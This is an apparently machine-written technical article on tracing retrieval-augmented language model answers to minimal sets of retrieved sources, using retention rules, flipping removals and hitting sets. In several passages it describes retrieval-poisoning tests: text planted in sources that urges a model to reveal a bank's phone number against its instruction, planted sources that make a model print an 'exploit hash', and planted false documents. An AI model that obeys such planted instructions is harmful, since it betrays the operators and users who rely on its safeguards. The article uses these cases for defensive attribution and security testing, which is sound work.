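# Minimal sets of retrieved sources that explain the outputs of retrieval-augmented language models

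## Retrieval-augmented generation and the problem of tracing an answer to its sources

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a language model answers a question using documents that a search system fetches for that question. The prompt, which is the text the model receives as input, contains both the question and the documents. Developers use RAG to give a model material that its training did not contain, such as a company's internal files or this week's news, without retraining it.

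The operator of a retrieval-augmented system can see which documents went in and what answer came out, but usually not which documents produced the answer. This matters when the answer is wrong or dangerous and somebody has to find the document at fault. One way to trace the answer is to rerun the model on different combinations of the documents and look for the smallest combinations that reliably produce it. Such a combination is a *minimal set*. A *source* is a document or passage that is included in the prompt or left out as a unit.

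### From question to answer

Part of the work happens before anyone asks anything. The designer splits a collection of documents into passages and builds a searchable index of them, a stage that Tang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in the Agentic Era*, count as a component of RAG in its own right. When a question arrives, a simple system then goes through four steps:

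1. The retriever, a search program, compares the question with the indexed passages. It may match words exactly, or it may compare lists of numbers that represent the meaning of each text.
2. The retriever ranks the passages by score and keeps the best *k*, where *k* is a number the designer has chosen, such as five or ten.
3. The system pastes those *k* sources into a prompt, along with the question and an instruction to answer from them.
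4. The language model generates an answer from the prompt.

Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues (2024), in *RAGE Against the Machine*, write retrieval-augmented generation as a = L(q, D), where q is the question, D the ordered list of retrieved sources, L the language model and a the answer. This notation makes it clear that an investigator can keep q and L fixed, change D, and see what happens to a.

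In newer, agentic systems, the model decides as it works whether to search, what to search for and how often. Sources may then arrive in several rounds, and removing one can change what the model searches for next. The methods below start from the simpler case of a fixed list of sources and a single prompt.

### Why the prompt does not reveal which sources the model used

The term RAG comes from Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, and their system did keep a partial record of where its words came from. It searched 21 million passages of Wikipedia. One version computed the probability of the next token (a word or piece of a word) separately for each retrieved passage z, and then added up the results:

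p(next token) = Σ p(z | question) × p(next token | question, z, text so far)

In each term of this sum, the first factor is the retriever's weight for the passage. Each passage's contribution to each token can be calculated from these terms. When the system wrote a quiz clue about Ernest Hemingway, one passage dominated at the word "Sun" in *The Sun Also Rises*, and another at the beginning of *A Farewell to Arms*. After the first token of each title, the weights evened out. Lewis and colleagues suspected that the generator could finish the titles from *trained knowledge*, meaning what it can answer without any retrieved source. When they gave the generator alone the words "The Sun", it completed the title. The clue therefore drew on two passages and on the model's training. A system that puts all its sources into one prompt computes a single probability for the next token, with no separate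 terms to inspect.

A model can also ignore the passages it is given. In *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?*, Pandey (2026) gave four small models, of 360 million to 7 billion parameters, passages that were certain to contain the answer. The largest model still got only 14.6 percent of the questions it could not answer unaided right, or about 21 percent under looser scoring. In most failures, the output had no meaningful overlap with the passage.

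Those passages did sometimes make the answers worse, though. When Pandey added a passage containing the answer, the 7-billion-parameter model missed 41.6 percent of the questions it had answered correctly without any passage. For the models of 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, ordinary search results did about as much harm as the passage with the answer. A source can apparently change an answer without supplying any of its content. Pandey's models were small, and he ran them in a compressed form, so large current models may behave quite differently. Still, anyone who tests sources by removing them should consider that this could happen.

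An answer may also draw on knowledge the model learned in training. On Natural Questions, a dataset of real questions typed into Google, Lewis and colleagues found that their system answered correctly 11.8 percent of the time when no retrieved passage contained the answer. Some of those passages may have held useful clues, so the figure probably overstates what came from training alone. *In RAG We Trust?* (2026) reports the opposite behaviour in a model told to answer only from the context. Given three true but off-topic passages, the model declined to answer in all 147 runs, although it reached 83.7 percent accuracy with no passages and a different instruction. How much trained knowledge enters an answer seems to depend on the model and the wording of the prompt, and it can't be determined from the sources and the answer without a test.

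### Four explanations of one answer

In an invented example, someone asks what year a town's footbridge opened, and the retriever returns three sources. S1, a council history, and S2, a newspaper article, both give 1932. S3 describes a later repair and doesn't give the opening date. The model answers "1932". It gives this answer whenever S1 or S2 is in the prompt, and otherwise answers "I don't know".

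The most familiar explanation is a citation that the model writes itself, for instance "1932 [S1]". Such a citation names a source that the model offers as support, which may not be the source that caused the answer. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes *corroborative* attribution, which finds sources that support a statement, from *contributive* attribution, which finds sources that caused the model to make it. If a model misreads a source, that source causes the resulting statement even though nothing in the prompt supports it. *Quantifying Document Impact in RAG-LLMs* (Gerami, Faghih and Duraiswami, 2026) also points out that models do not always follow an instruction to cite, and that requiring one citation per sentence works badly for an answer built from several documents.

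An *attribution score* estimates how much a single source influences the output. One simple score for the footbridge example is the share of combinations with the source that yield "1932", minus the share of combinations without it that do. S1 and S2 each get 0.5, and S3 gets 0. The scores would be the same if the model had needed S1 and S2 together to name a year. They rank the sources correctly in both cases, but they do not distinguish two sources that can each produce the answer alone from two that can only produce it together.

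Scores can still be good at identifying a single document that caused a wrong answer. Gerami and colleagues planted one false document among the sources for each question and collected the wrong answers that followed. The planted document had the highest score for 86 percent of those answers. Asking the model which document was false worked nearly as well, trailing by one to seven percentage points depending on the model and dataset.

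A *flipping removal* is a set of sources that changes the answer when removed from the full context (the prompt with all the retrieved sources in it). Much of the literature calls this a counterfactual explanation. In the footbridge example, removing only S1 or only S2 doesn't change the answer, because the other source is still there, so a flipping removal has to include both.

Minimal sets, stated as if-then rules, show which sources are enough to produce an answer. The footbridge example has two rules. If S1 is in the prompt, the model names 1932 whichever other retrieved sources are present, and the same is true of S2. If the model had needed both sources, there would be a single rule containing S1 and S2, and removing either one would flip the answer. Rules and removals that flip the answer therefore both distinguish these two cases, which the scores did not. Some rules concern the absence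 of sources.

### The combinations of sources

To check such a rule, one has to run the model on combinations of the sources. Each source is either in the prompt or out of it, so *n* sources give 2 to the power *n* combinations, including the full context and the prompt with no sources at all. Three sources give 8 combinations and ten give 1,024. The 8 combinations of three sources fall into levels by size:

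```
3 sources               {S1, S2, S3}
                      /      |       \
2 sources     {S1, S2}    {S1, S3}    {S2, S3}
                 |    \ /         \ /    |
                 |    / \         / \    |
1 source        {S1}        {S2}        {S3}
                      \      |       /
0 sources                   { }
```

Each line joins a set to one with one fewer source. Mathematicians call this arrangement a lattice. In the footbridge case, all eight sets except {S3} and the empty set { } yield "1932". For the rule about S1 to hold, {S1} and every set reachable from it by moving up the lines must yield "1932": {S1, S2}, {S1, S3} and {S1, S2, S3}.

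A rule covers every combination that includes its sources, which makes it informative but also laborious to confirm. A rule about one source covers 4 combinations when there are three sources in total and 512 when there are ten.

### From Anchors to RUBEN

If-then explanations of this sort are older than RAG. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, devised them for models that predict a category, such as whether a review is positive or negative. An anchor is a set of conditions that practically fixes the prediction, whatever the rest of the input looks like. Their best-known example is a sentiment model that almost always predicts "positive" when the words "not" and "bad" are both in the sentence. To test an anchor A, their program keeps its words, replaces others at random with similar words of the same part of speech, and estimates how often the prediction survives:

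precision(A) = probability that f(z) = f(x), for altered sentences z that contain A

Here f is the model and x is the original sentence. The precision has to reach a threshold, which Ribeiro and colleagues set at 0.95. Among the rules that reach it, they prefer the one with the greatest coverage, which is the share of sentences a rule applies to.

They objected that readers apply scores where they do not hold. A reader who sees a positive score for "not" in one sentence may expect "not" to be favourable in the next, where it precedes "good". An earlier paper, *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), already sought the shortest rule with high precision, so the interest in small sets began early. *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023) illustrates such a rule with a restaurant review in which four words together give a positive prediction with a precision of 0.97, though the rule covers only 12 percent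 of cases.

RAGE, the 2024 tool from Rorseth and colleagues, treats retrieved documents as the inputs to remove or keep. In one demonstration, a user asks which of Novak Djokovic, Roger Federer and Rafael Nadal is the best tennis player, and the model answers Federer when all the retrieved documents are in the prompt. RAGE reruns the model on combinations of the documents and reports that the first document, a ranking by match wins, was in every combination that led to "Federer".

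Rorseth and colleagues called this a rule, but it goes from the answer to the source, the opposite direction from the rules above. The document was present whenever the model's answer was "Federer", but this doesn't guarantee that the model will answer "Federer" whenever the document is present, whichever other sources accompany it. In the footbridge example, RAGE would find no rule of this kind, because no source is present in all six combinations that yield "1932". Going from source to answer gives the two rules about S1 and S2.

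The direction changed in October 2025 with *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems* (Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues, 2025), which defines a rule by what follows when certain sources are present or absent, across all combinations of the rest. The researchers claim that this formulation is the first of its kind for RAG. The same five researchers had already used the word "rule" for RAGE's output, so the definition is best seen as the new contribution.

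The running example fits the level diagram. A user asks for an effective treatment for Long COVID, the retriever supplies three sources, and the model recommends calcium supplements. A second language model checks each answer against a list of treatments known to work. The recommendation is ineffective by this check in all four source combinations that contain S2, so {S2} is a rule.

This rule has to hold for every combination of sources, whereas an anchor only has to hold with high probability. Checking every combination is feasible because there are so few sources. Three sources have only eight combinations, while there are too many sentences containing "not bad" to test them all. Rorseth and colleagues treat about ten sources as the practical limit for an exhaustive search.

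In May 2026, Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues presented *RUBEN*, an interactive web tool that implements the 2025 method and applies it to security testing. In its finance example, the model has an instruction never to give out contact details for banks. The user asks for a bank's customer service number and plants text in two of the retrieved sources, S1 and S3, urging the model to disclose it. With a weaker model, the tool finds one minimal rule, {S1, S3}, meaning that the model reliably gives the number only when both planted texts are present. With a stronger model, the tool finds no rule, which Rorseth and colleagues take as a sign that the safeguard held.

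## Deciding what to test: the output condition, the sources and how to remove them

A search for minimal sets applies one test to many combinations of sources. Before starting, the investigator has to decide which property of the output to test for, how to divide the retrieved text into sources, and what, if anything, to put in place of a removed source. Each choice can change which sets the search finds.

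### One answer, three output conditions

An *output condition* is a yes-or-no test on the model's output, such as whether it names 1932. Rorseth and colleagues write it as a function O, which equals 1 when an output meets the condition and 0 when it doesn't, and they let the user choose the condition. An output has many properties, and different sources may be responsible for each.

Suppose someone asks how many people may stand on the footbridge at once. The correct limit is 40, but none of the three retrieved sources gives it. A guidebook (G) gives 60, a newspaper (N) gives 80 and a walker's blog (B) gives 25. The model repeats the figure from whichever source comes first in the prompt, and the sources always appear in the order G, N, B. With no sources, it answers "I don't know".

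| Sources in the prompt | Answer | Gives 60 | Is unsafe (above 40) | Is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G, N, B | 60 | yes | yes | yes |
| G, N | 60 | yes | yes | yes |
| G, B | 60 | yes | yes | yes |
| N, B | 80 | no | yes | yes |
| G | 60 | yes | yes | yes |
| N | 80 | no | yes | yes |
| B | 25 | no | no | yes |
| none | I don't know | no | no | unclear |

The condition "gives 60" has one minimal rule, {G}, while "is unsafe" has two, {G} and {N}. An investigator who only asked where the 60 came from would remove the guidebook, and the model would then answer 80, which is worse.

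The result for "is wrong" depends on whether "I don't know" counts as wrong. If it doesn't, the minimal rules are {G}, {N} and {B}. If it does, the answer is wrong in all eight combinations. The minimal set is then empty, because no source is needed to make the answer wrong, and the fault lies in what the retriever failed to find.

A rule about which sources are present always covers the full context, so the full-context answer has to meet the condition. Here that answer is wrong, so the condition "is correct" gives no rule. Explaining a wrong answer with such a rule requires the condition "is wrong".

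Rorseth and colleagues treat refusals in two ways in their 2025 paper. In the Long COVID example, only an ineffective recommendation meets the condition, so a refusal to recommend anything doesn't. In their experiments on HotpotQA, a dataset of questions that each require facts from two Wikipedia articles, any answer that doesn't match the reference answer, including "N/A", counts as "inconsistent". Both treatments are reasonable, but the investigator should choose how to treat refusals before looking at any results.

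### Exact matches, patterns and model judges

Exact comparison suits short answers. In the HotpotQA experiments, the program removes capitalization, punctuation and accents from the model's answer and the reference answer, then checks whether the two are identical. This takes almost no compute and always gives the same result for the same answer. But it rejects "It opened in 1932" when the reference is "1932".

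Looser matching can accept wrong answers. In *CUE-R*, a study of what single passages contribute to an answer, Jain and Vedam (2026) also accept answers with an F1 score of at least 0.8 against the reference. F1 combines the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference with the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. If the reference is "The bridge opened in May 1932", the answer "The bridge opened in May 1934" would be accepted, because the two have five of their six words in common and an F1 of 0.83.

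A pattern search looks for a string or a format anywhere in the output. It works best when the investigator can choose the string. In a security example from the 2025 paper, the planted sources are meant to make the model print an "exploit hash", a code that is unlikely to appear by chance. In RUBEN's bank example, Rorseth and colleagues suggest searching the output for phone numbers. This search would count an invented number as a breach of the safeguard, and it could miss a real one written out in words.

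Keyword searches can also fail on negation. *In RAG We Trust?* gives the example "Madrid, not Paris", which contains the correct keyword but denies the correct answer. Its scoring now checks for a refusal first and ignores keywords inside a negation. Of the answers that repeated a planted false value, 57.6 percent also declined to commit, so a search for the value and a search for a refusal would both match the same output.

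Some conditions have no fixed wording. Another RUBEN example tests whether a company's assistant discloses personal data, which can take many forms. Here Rorseth and colleagues use a *model judge*, a second language model that decides whether an output meets the condition. In the HotpotQA experiments, GPT-5 Mini judges only the answers that fail the exact comparison, and its prompt contains the question and the reference answer.

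### How reliable the model judge was

Rorseth and colleagues checked this judge on a random sample of 100 of its judgments, each covering ten answers that a model had given to the same prompt. An expert compared the answers with the reference. Of the answers the judge accepted, 98.89 percent matched the reference (precision). The judge accepted all of the matching answers (100 percent recall) and 0.90 percent of the non-matching ones (the false positive rate).

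These rates are consistent with a total of 1,000 answers, of which 445 were correctly accepted, 5 wrongly accepted and 550 correctly rejected. These counts are reconstructed from the percentages, and moving one or two answers between correctly accepted and correctly rejected would fit equally well. A total of 100 answers would not fit, because wrongly accepting even one of at most 100 non-matching answers would give an error rate of at least 1 percent.

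The result is good, but the task was fairly easy because the judge was given the right answer and only had to decide whether a short reply meant the same thing. This check doesn't cover deciding whether a reply contradicts the clinical evidence, which takes more judgement. Ten answers to one prompt also tend to resemble each other, so the sample carries less information than 1,000 unrelated answers would.

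The judge erred only by being too lenient, which can make a set of sources look sufficient when it isn't. Even a small error rate adds up when a rule depends on many tests.

The judge's mistakes mostly involved truncated answers. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of the models under test, often wrote out its reasoning despite an instruction to give only the final answer, and reached the 100-token limit. The truncated answers that the judge wrongly accepted typically mentioned the right answer as a candidate but ended before choosing it. A higher token limit would probably prevent many of these mistakes.

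Other cases depend on what the investigator wants to know. For a question about which league a basketball player's team competes in, the reference answer is "NBA G League". A model answered "NBA Development League", the league's earlier name. The judge accepted this and the expert agreed, which seems right for measuring correctness. But someone trying to find out which source is out of date would want to distinguish the two names, and an exact match would do that better.

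A model judge may also contradict itself. Jain and Garimella (2025), in *Knowing What's Missing*, repeatedly asked a language model whether a text contained enough information to answer a question. For a question about Metallica's earnings from its 2004 tour, the model judged the text sufficient in one run and insufficient in another. Conflicts became much more common when the number of runs rose from one to two, and levelled off after four. Their task was harder than comparing an answer with a reference, so the amount of disagreement may not carry over. The possibility of such conflicts is still a reason to use code for the output condition wherever code can express it.

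### Documents, passages or sentences

The next decision is what to count as one source. A whole document is often the most practical unit, because the person who maintains a collection can withdraw or correct a document. But a long document may contain one false sentence among many useful ones. A rule that identifies only the document doesn't locate that sentence, and removing the document also removes the useful material. If the answer then changes, the investigator can't tell whether losing the false sentence or losing the useful material changed it.

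Removing smaller units locates the text behind an answer more precisely. In *Attributing Response to Context*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) delete one sentence at a time. After each deletion, they measure how far the model's probabilities for the words of its original answer shift, without generating a new answer. When a model answered that a mosquito has two wings, the method picked out a single Wikipedia sentence that lists the insect's body parts and mentions "a pair of wings".

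Testing sentences one at a time is feasible even in long contexts where testing every combination of them is not. In the samples that Li and colleagues drew from three question-answering datasets, the average context had 4.8 sentences in TyDi QA, 51.1 in HotpotQA and 93.6 in MuSiQue. Five sentences give 32 combinations, while 51 give about 2 quadrillion. HotpotQA has only ten passages per question, so testing combinations of passages is still feasible.

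Sentences also depend on one another. If a council history reads "The footbridge replaced a ferry. It opened in 1932", deleting the first sentence leaves "it" without a referent, so the second no longer gives the bridge's opening date. Passages depend on one another less, and they are a reasonable default when a system already retrieves text in passages. An investigator who finds a suspicious passage can then test its sentences separately.

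### Taking a source out

Only the sources should change between runs, so the question, the instructions and the retrieval step must stay fixed. In a medical case study by Rorseth and colleagues, the model writes its own search queries before it sees any documents, so rerunning the whole system might retrieve different documents. The investigator should therefore retrieve once, save the list and build every prompt from it in the original order.

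The simplest way to remove a source is to delete its text. If the prompt numbers its sources, deleting the first one renumbers the rest, and this can affect the output. One answer reported in *In RAG We Trust?* refers to a source by its number ("according to statement 2"). Giving each source a permanent label avoids the renumbering.

The main objection to deleting sources is that it creates prompts the system wouldn't normally produce, such as a prompt with two sources when the system always retrieves ten. If the answer changes after a deletion, the cause might be the shorter prompt rather than the missing content.

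One remedy is to fill the gap with other text of the same length. *Context or Knowledge* (2026) uses single-sentence documents with the same number of tokens. For the question about the capital of France, the true document names Paris. The possible replacements are a false statement that the capital is Tokyo, a true statement about the capital of Canada, and "Snow melted slowly on the hills." The sentence about snow only removes the information, whereas the one about Tokyo also gives the model a rival answer.

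Jain and Vedam compared deletion with replacement. For each question, they picked one of five retrieved passages, preferably one that the model had cited and the dataset marked as necessary. They then deleted it, replaced it with a related passage that doesn't support the answer, or added a second copy of it.

| Dataset and model | Original | Deleted | Replaced | Duplicated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
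| HotpotQA, Qwen-3 8B | 58.5% | 28.5% | 27.0% | 58.5% |
| 2WikiMultihopQA, Qwen-3 8B | 54.0% | 39.0% | 37.0% | 51.0% |
| HotpotQA, GPT-5.2 | 69.0% | 48.0% | 49.0% | 67.0% |

The figures are the shares of correct answers. Replacing a passage lowered accuracy about as much as deleting it, so a shorter prompt can't account for most of the loss. But these are averages over 100 or 200 questions, so the two methods could still give different results for a particular question.

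Another control is to delete something that shouldn't matter. *Does the Selected Object Reach the Reader?* (2026) took 64 cases in which a model had earlier answered correctly with a certain passage and incorrectly without it. Deleting that passage again lowered the rate of exact answers by 77.6 percentage points. After a sham deletion in 59 of the cases, the rate was 81.4 points higher than after the real deletion and not clearly different from the rate with the intact prompt. The size of the effect reflects how the cases were selected, but the contrast between real and sham deletion is strong evidence that the passage's content mattered, not its length.

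Replacement text can also affect the output. *In RAG We Trust?* reports that the model refused to answer when given only off-topic passages. The choice of replacement may matter less when most of the context stays in place. In a further test on HotpotQA, Jain and Vedam tried replacements that were random, similar to the question or similar to the removed passage, and the model got 35.4 percent right with each kind.

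For most purposes, it makes sense to search by deleting sources, which requires no choice of filler, and then repeat the decisive tests with filler in place of the deleted sources. If the results differ, the explanation should include both.

Neither method shows that the words of an answer came from the source. *Cited but Unused* (2026) tested whether the drop in a claim's probability after deleting a passage reveals where the claim came from. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, deleting one passage scored between 0.541 and 0.667 across six models. The suggested reason is that a deletion withdraws support from every possible answer at once and doesn't make the model choose between them. These tests measured changes in probability, not in the answer itself, but the same caution seems to apply to both.

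Whatever the method, the investigator should save each prompt as the model received it. An earlier version of *In RAG We Trust?* had a programming error that put one corrupted passage into every prompt of the baseline, which was meant to have none. The rerun logged the edits, and the log also showed that when the program was set to alter numbers in all three passages, it did so in only 6 percent of cases, because most passages had no suitable number.

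### The prompt with no sources

In the HotpotQA experiments, Rorseth and colleagues did not run the model on the one remaining combination, the empty context. Their program filled in "N/A", which counted as inconsistent with the reference answer. The prompt told the model to return "N/A" if it couldn't infer an answer from the sources, so a model that followed this instruction would have given the same output. But when necessary sources were missing, the models often guessed instead, and many of the guesses were right.

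Filling in "N/A" for the empty context, instead of running the model on it, assumes that the model can't answer without sources. Suppose the model in the original footbridge example had learned the opening date in training and gave "1932" for every combination of sources, including none. With "N/A" filled in for the empty context, the search would report three minimal rules, {S1}, {S2} and {S3}. A reader would conclude that each source is enough to produce the answer, even S3, which doesn't contain the date. Running the model on the empty context would replace all three with a single rule that contains no sources.

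The shortcut also affects rules about absent sources. Such a rule holds if the output meets the condition whenever certain sources are missing. This includes the empty context, so if the model answers correctly with no sources, every rule of the form "without these sources, the answer is wrong" is false. The HotpotQA experiments always counted the empty context as wrong, so it could never disprove such a rule.

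This may well have mattered for some of the questions. When Jain and Garimella removed the HotpotQA questions that GPT-4o could answer without context, only 2,291 of 7,405 were left. Qwen-3 8B, a smaller model, did less well without context. Jain and Vedam found that it got 22 percent right with no passages and 58 percent with them.

Deleting sources one at a time cannot replace running the model with an empty context. Li and colleagues suggest that the system should report that it used no evidence if every sentence has a very small score. But two sentences that both contain the answer would also get small scores. Jain and Vedam saw this pattern in 13.7 percent of 51 questions, where deleting either of two supporting passages did no harm but deleting both did.

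Testing the model with an empty context takes one more call, but the investigator has to choose the instruction. "Answer only from the context" makes little sense when there is no context. The search should still keep that instruction and leave the space for the sources blank, because otherwise the instruction and the sources would both change at once. A separate run that asks the model to answer from memory can then show whether it can produce the answer without the sources.

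## Choosing which kind of minimal set to look for

After choosing an output condition and a way of removing sources, the investigator has to choose what kind of set to look for. The options are a set that produces the answer by itself, one that produces it whatever else is in the prompt, or one whose removal changes the answer. These sets can contain different sources for the same answer.

### An example with four sources

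In another invented example, someone asks when a town's road bridge opened, and the retriever returns four sources:

- A, a council history, gives 1932 as the opening year.
- B, an engineer's memoir, explains that the council postponed the opening from 1931.
- C, a bus timetable, is irrelevant.
- D, a newspaper notice from 1930, announces an opening in 1931.

The model names 1932 exactly when A is in the prompt and either D is absent or B is present. Without A, it has no source for the year. A and D conflict, so when both are present, the model names 1932 only if B is also there to explain the conflict. The output condition is "names 1932", and we assume the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt.

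### The definitions

Let N be the set of all retrieved sources, here {A, B, C, D}. For any combination T of them, write O(T) = 1 if the output meets the condition when T is the whole context, and O(T) = 0 if it doesn't. There are four kinds of set:

- A set S is *sufficient alone* if O(S) = 1.
- S is a *retention rule* if O(T) = 1 for every combination T that contains all of S.
- S is an *omission rule* if O(T) = 1 for every combination T that contains nothing from S.
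- S is a *flipping removal* if O(N) = 1 but O(N \ S) = 0, where N \ S means all the sources except those in S.

Rorseth and colleagues defined retention and omission rules in their 2025 paper. Their earlier tool, RAGE, looks for the other two kinds. It searches "top-down" for sources whose removal changes the full-context answer, and "bottom-up" for sources whose addition to an empty context changes the answer to a chosen one.

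Testing whether a set of sources is sufficient on its own takes one prompt. Testing whether removing a set changes the answer takes one prompt in addition to the one with the full context. Testing a rule usually takes many prompts.

The table shows which kinds, if any, each of the 16 sets belongs to. The omission rules in the last column are for the opposite condition, "does not name 1932".

| Set | Sufficient alone | Retention rule | Flipping removal | Omission rule for "does not name 1932" |
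|---|---|---|---|---|
| { } | no | no | no | no |
| {A} | yes, minimal | no | yes, minimal | yes, minimal |
| {B} | no | no | yes, minimal | no |
| {C} | no | no | no | no |
| {D} | no | no | no | no |
| {A, B} | yes | yes, minimal | yes | yes |
| {A, C} | yes | no | yes | yes |
| {A, D} | no | no | yes | yes |
| {B, C} | no | no | yes | no |
| {B, D} | no | no | no | no |
| {C, D} | no | no | no | no |
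| {A, B, C} | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| {A, B, D} | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| {A, C, D} | no | no | yes | yes |
| {B, C, D} | no | no | no | no |
| {A, B, C, D} | yes | yes | yes | yes |

The "sufficient alone" column shows whether the model names 1932 when the set is the whole context. It therefore also gives the model's behaviour in all 16 cases, and the other columns can be derived from it.

Six sets are sufficient alone. All of them contain A, and {A} is one of them, so {A} is the only minimal one.

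{A} isn't a retention rule, because {A, D} contains it and doesn't yield 1932. {A, C} isn't one either, because {A, C, D} doesn't yield 1932. All four combinations that contain both A and B yield 1932, so {A, B} is a retention rule. Neither {A} nor {B} is a rule by itself, and every other rule contains both A and B, so {A, B} is the only minimal retention rule.

Removing A from the full context leaves {B, C, D}, and removing B leaves {A, C, D}. Neither yields 1932, so {A} and {B} are both flipping removals. They are the only minimal ones, because removing C, D or both does not change the answer.

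The model never names 1932 without A, so {A} is an omission rule for "does not name 1932". Every omission rule for this condition must include A, because otherwise the context could contain A alone, and the model would name 1932. {A} is therefore the only minimal omission rule. The original condition, "names 1932", has no omission rule because the model doesn't name 1932 when the context is empty.

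### Minimal and smallest

A set is *minimal* if it has the required property and no proper subset of it does. Rorseth and colleagues use the term in this sense in RUBEN. One minimal set may be larger than another. If {A} and {B, C} were retention rules but {B} and {C} were not, both rules would be minimal, but only {A} would be the smallest.

Chowdhury and Manocha (2026) use "minimal" differently in *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces*. They study which steps of its written reasoning a model needs to keep its answer. Their "minimal core" is the smallest sufficient subset of steps. They call a subset "irreducible" if dropping any single step loses the answer, and they point out that an irreducible subset can be larger than the minimal core.

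An irreducible set may not be minimal in the sense used here. For example, a model might answer 1932 when given {A} or {A, B, D}, but not when given any two of those three sources. Removing any one source from {A, B, D} then loses the answer, but removing both B and D keeps it. Someone who tried only single deletions would stop at three sources and miss that A alone is enough.

Retention rules don't have this problem. If {A} were a retention rule, then {A, B} would be one too, because every combination that contains A and B contains A. In general, any set that contains a retention rule is also a retention rule. To confirm that a retention rule is minimal, it is therefore enough to check that the set stops being a rule whenever a single source is removed.

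### Adding a source can undo an answer

An output condition is *monotone* if adding sources never makes it fail once it holds. The bridge example isn't monotone, because the model outputs 1932 with A alone, doesn't with A and D, and does again with A, B and D. Real models can behave this way too. When Pandey gave small models a passage, they got many of the questions wrong that they had answered correctly without one.

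Adding any retrieved source to a retention rule nevertheless produces another retention rule. Rorseth and colleagues express this as a recursion, in which a set is a valid retention rule if its own prompt meets the condition and every set formed by adding one more retrieved source is also a valid rule. They call this property monotonicity and use it to speed up their search. It follows from the word "every" in the definition, so it holds however erratically the model behaves and doesn't imply that the model's answers are monotone.

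If removing some sources flips the answer, removing more along with them may not. Removing B changes the answer, but removing both B and D brings 1932 back, because D is the notice that contradicted A.

If a condition is monotone, every set that is sufficient alone is also a retention rule, so there is no need to distinguish the two. If a set is sufficient alone but isn't a retention rule, as with {A} in the bridge example, some other retrieved source must be able to undo its effect.

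A retention rule exists only if the full-context output meets the condition, in which case the full set N is itself a rule. A search that finds no retention rule therefore shows only that the full context didn't produce the output. In the RUBEN demonstrations, where the output is a breach of a safeguard, a smaller combination of sources might still produce it.

### Rules and flipping removals determine each other

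Retention rules and flipping removals can each be worked out from the other using *hitting sets*. A set hits a collection of sets if it shares at least one member with each of them. For example, {A, B} hits the collection {A}, {B}, and so does any larger set that contains A and B.

If the full-context output meets the condition, a set S of sources is a retention rule exactly when it shares at least one source with every flipping removal.

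Every retention rule S shares at least one source with every flipping removal R. If they shared none, all of S would still be in the prompt after R was removed. The output would then have to meet the condition because S is a retention rule, and fail it because R is a flipping removal, which is impossible.

Now suppose S shares a source with every flipping removal, and let T be any combination that contains S. The sources missing from T, N \ T, include none from S, so N \ T can't be a flipping removal. The condition therefore still holds when those sources are removed from the full context, which leaves T, so O(T) = 1. Since this is true for every T that contains S, S is a retention rule.

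It's enough to check S against the minimal flipping removals, because every flipping removal contains a minimal one. The minimal retention rules are therefore the minimal hitting sets of the minimal flipping removals. In the bridge example, the minimal flipping removals are {A} and {B}, and the only minimal set that hits both is {A, B}.

Conversely, the minimal flipping removals are the minimal hitting sets of the minimal retention rules. Suppose R hits every retention rule. The sources left after removing R then aren't a rule, so some combination containing them fails the condition. That combination is the full context with some or all of R removed, so R contains a flipping removal, although R may not be one itself. For example, {B, D} hits the rule {A, B}, but only the removal of B by itself changes the answer. If R is a minimal hitting set, no smaller part of it can flip the answer, because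 any part that did would also hit every rule, so R itself must be the flipping removal.

A similar relation connects the other two kinds. A set is an omission rule for "does not name 1932" exactly when it shares a source with every combination that yields 1932, because otherwise one of those combinations could occur with the whole set absent. The minimal omission rules for the opposite of a condition are therefore the minimal hitting sets of the minimal sets that are sufficient alone for that condition. In the bridge example, the minimal omission rule and the minimal set that is sufficient alone are both {A}.

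### Where the result comes from

The result is much older than retrieval-augmented generation. Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, proved a version of it for finding faulty components in a machine. One of his examples is a full adder, a circuit of five logic gates that adds three binary digits. The circuit in his example produces two wrong outputs when given the inputs 1, 0 and 1.

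Reiter defines a *conflict set* as a set of components that can't all be working normally, given the observation. In the adder, the two exclusive-or gates X1 and X2 form one minimal conflict set, because if both worked, the first output would be right. X1, the and-gate A2 and the or-gate O1 form the other, because if all three worked, the second output would be right. A *diagnosis* is a minimal set of components whose failure would account for the observation, with all the rest working. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are the minimal hitting sets of the conflict sets. For the adder they are {X1}, {X2, A2} and {X2, O1}. All three are minimal, but {X1} has the fewest components.

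Retention rules correspond to conflict sets, and minimal flipping removals correspond to diagnoses. The gates in a conflict set can't all be working given the observed outputs, and the sources in a retention rule can't all be present when the output condition fails. Both kinds of set are closed under addition. For example, if two gates can't both be working, then those two and a third can't all be working either.

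The theorem has held up, but one of Reiter's procedures for calculating hitting sets takes shortcuts that can miss some of the minimal ones. Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson showed this in *A Correction to the Algorithm in Reiter's Theory of Diagnosis* and supplied a corrected version. In their example, the collection {a, b}, {b, c}, {a, c}, {b, d}, {b} has two minimal hitting sets, {a, b} and {b, c}, but Reiter's procedure can discard the branch that leads to {a, b} after closing the other path to it. The error arises only when one set in the collection contains another, so it can't affect someone who starts from minimal flipping removals.

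*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues, 2020) extends Reiter's theorem to machine-learning classifiers. An *abductive explanation* is a minimal set of input features that guarantees the prediction, whatever values the other features take. A *contrastive explanation* is a minimal set of features that can change the prediction while the others keep their values. The paper proves that the abductive explanations are the minimal hitting sets of the contrastive ones, and vice versa.

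This applies to retrieved sources if each source is a feature with two values, present and absent, and the full context is the input to explain. Abductive explanations are minimal retention rules, and contrastive explanations are minimal flipping removals. Ignatiev and colleagues assume a model that can be written out in logic, which isn't practical for a large language model. But if the language model gives a fixed answer for each combination of sources, its behaviour is a table with one row per combination, and the theorem holds for any such table.

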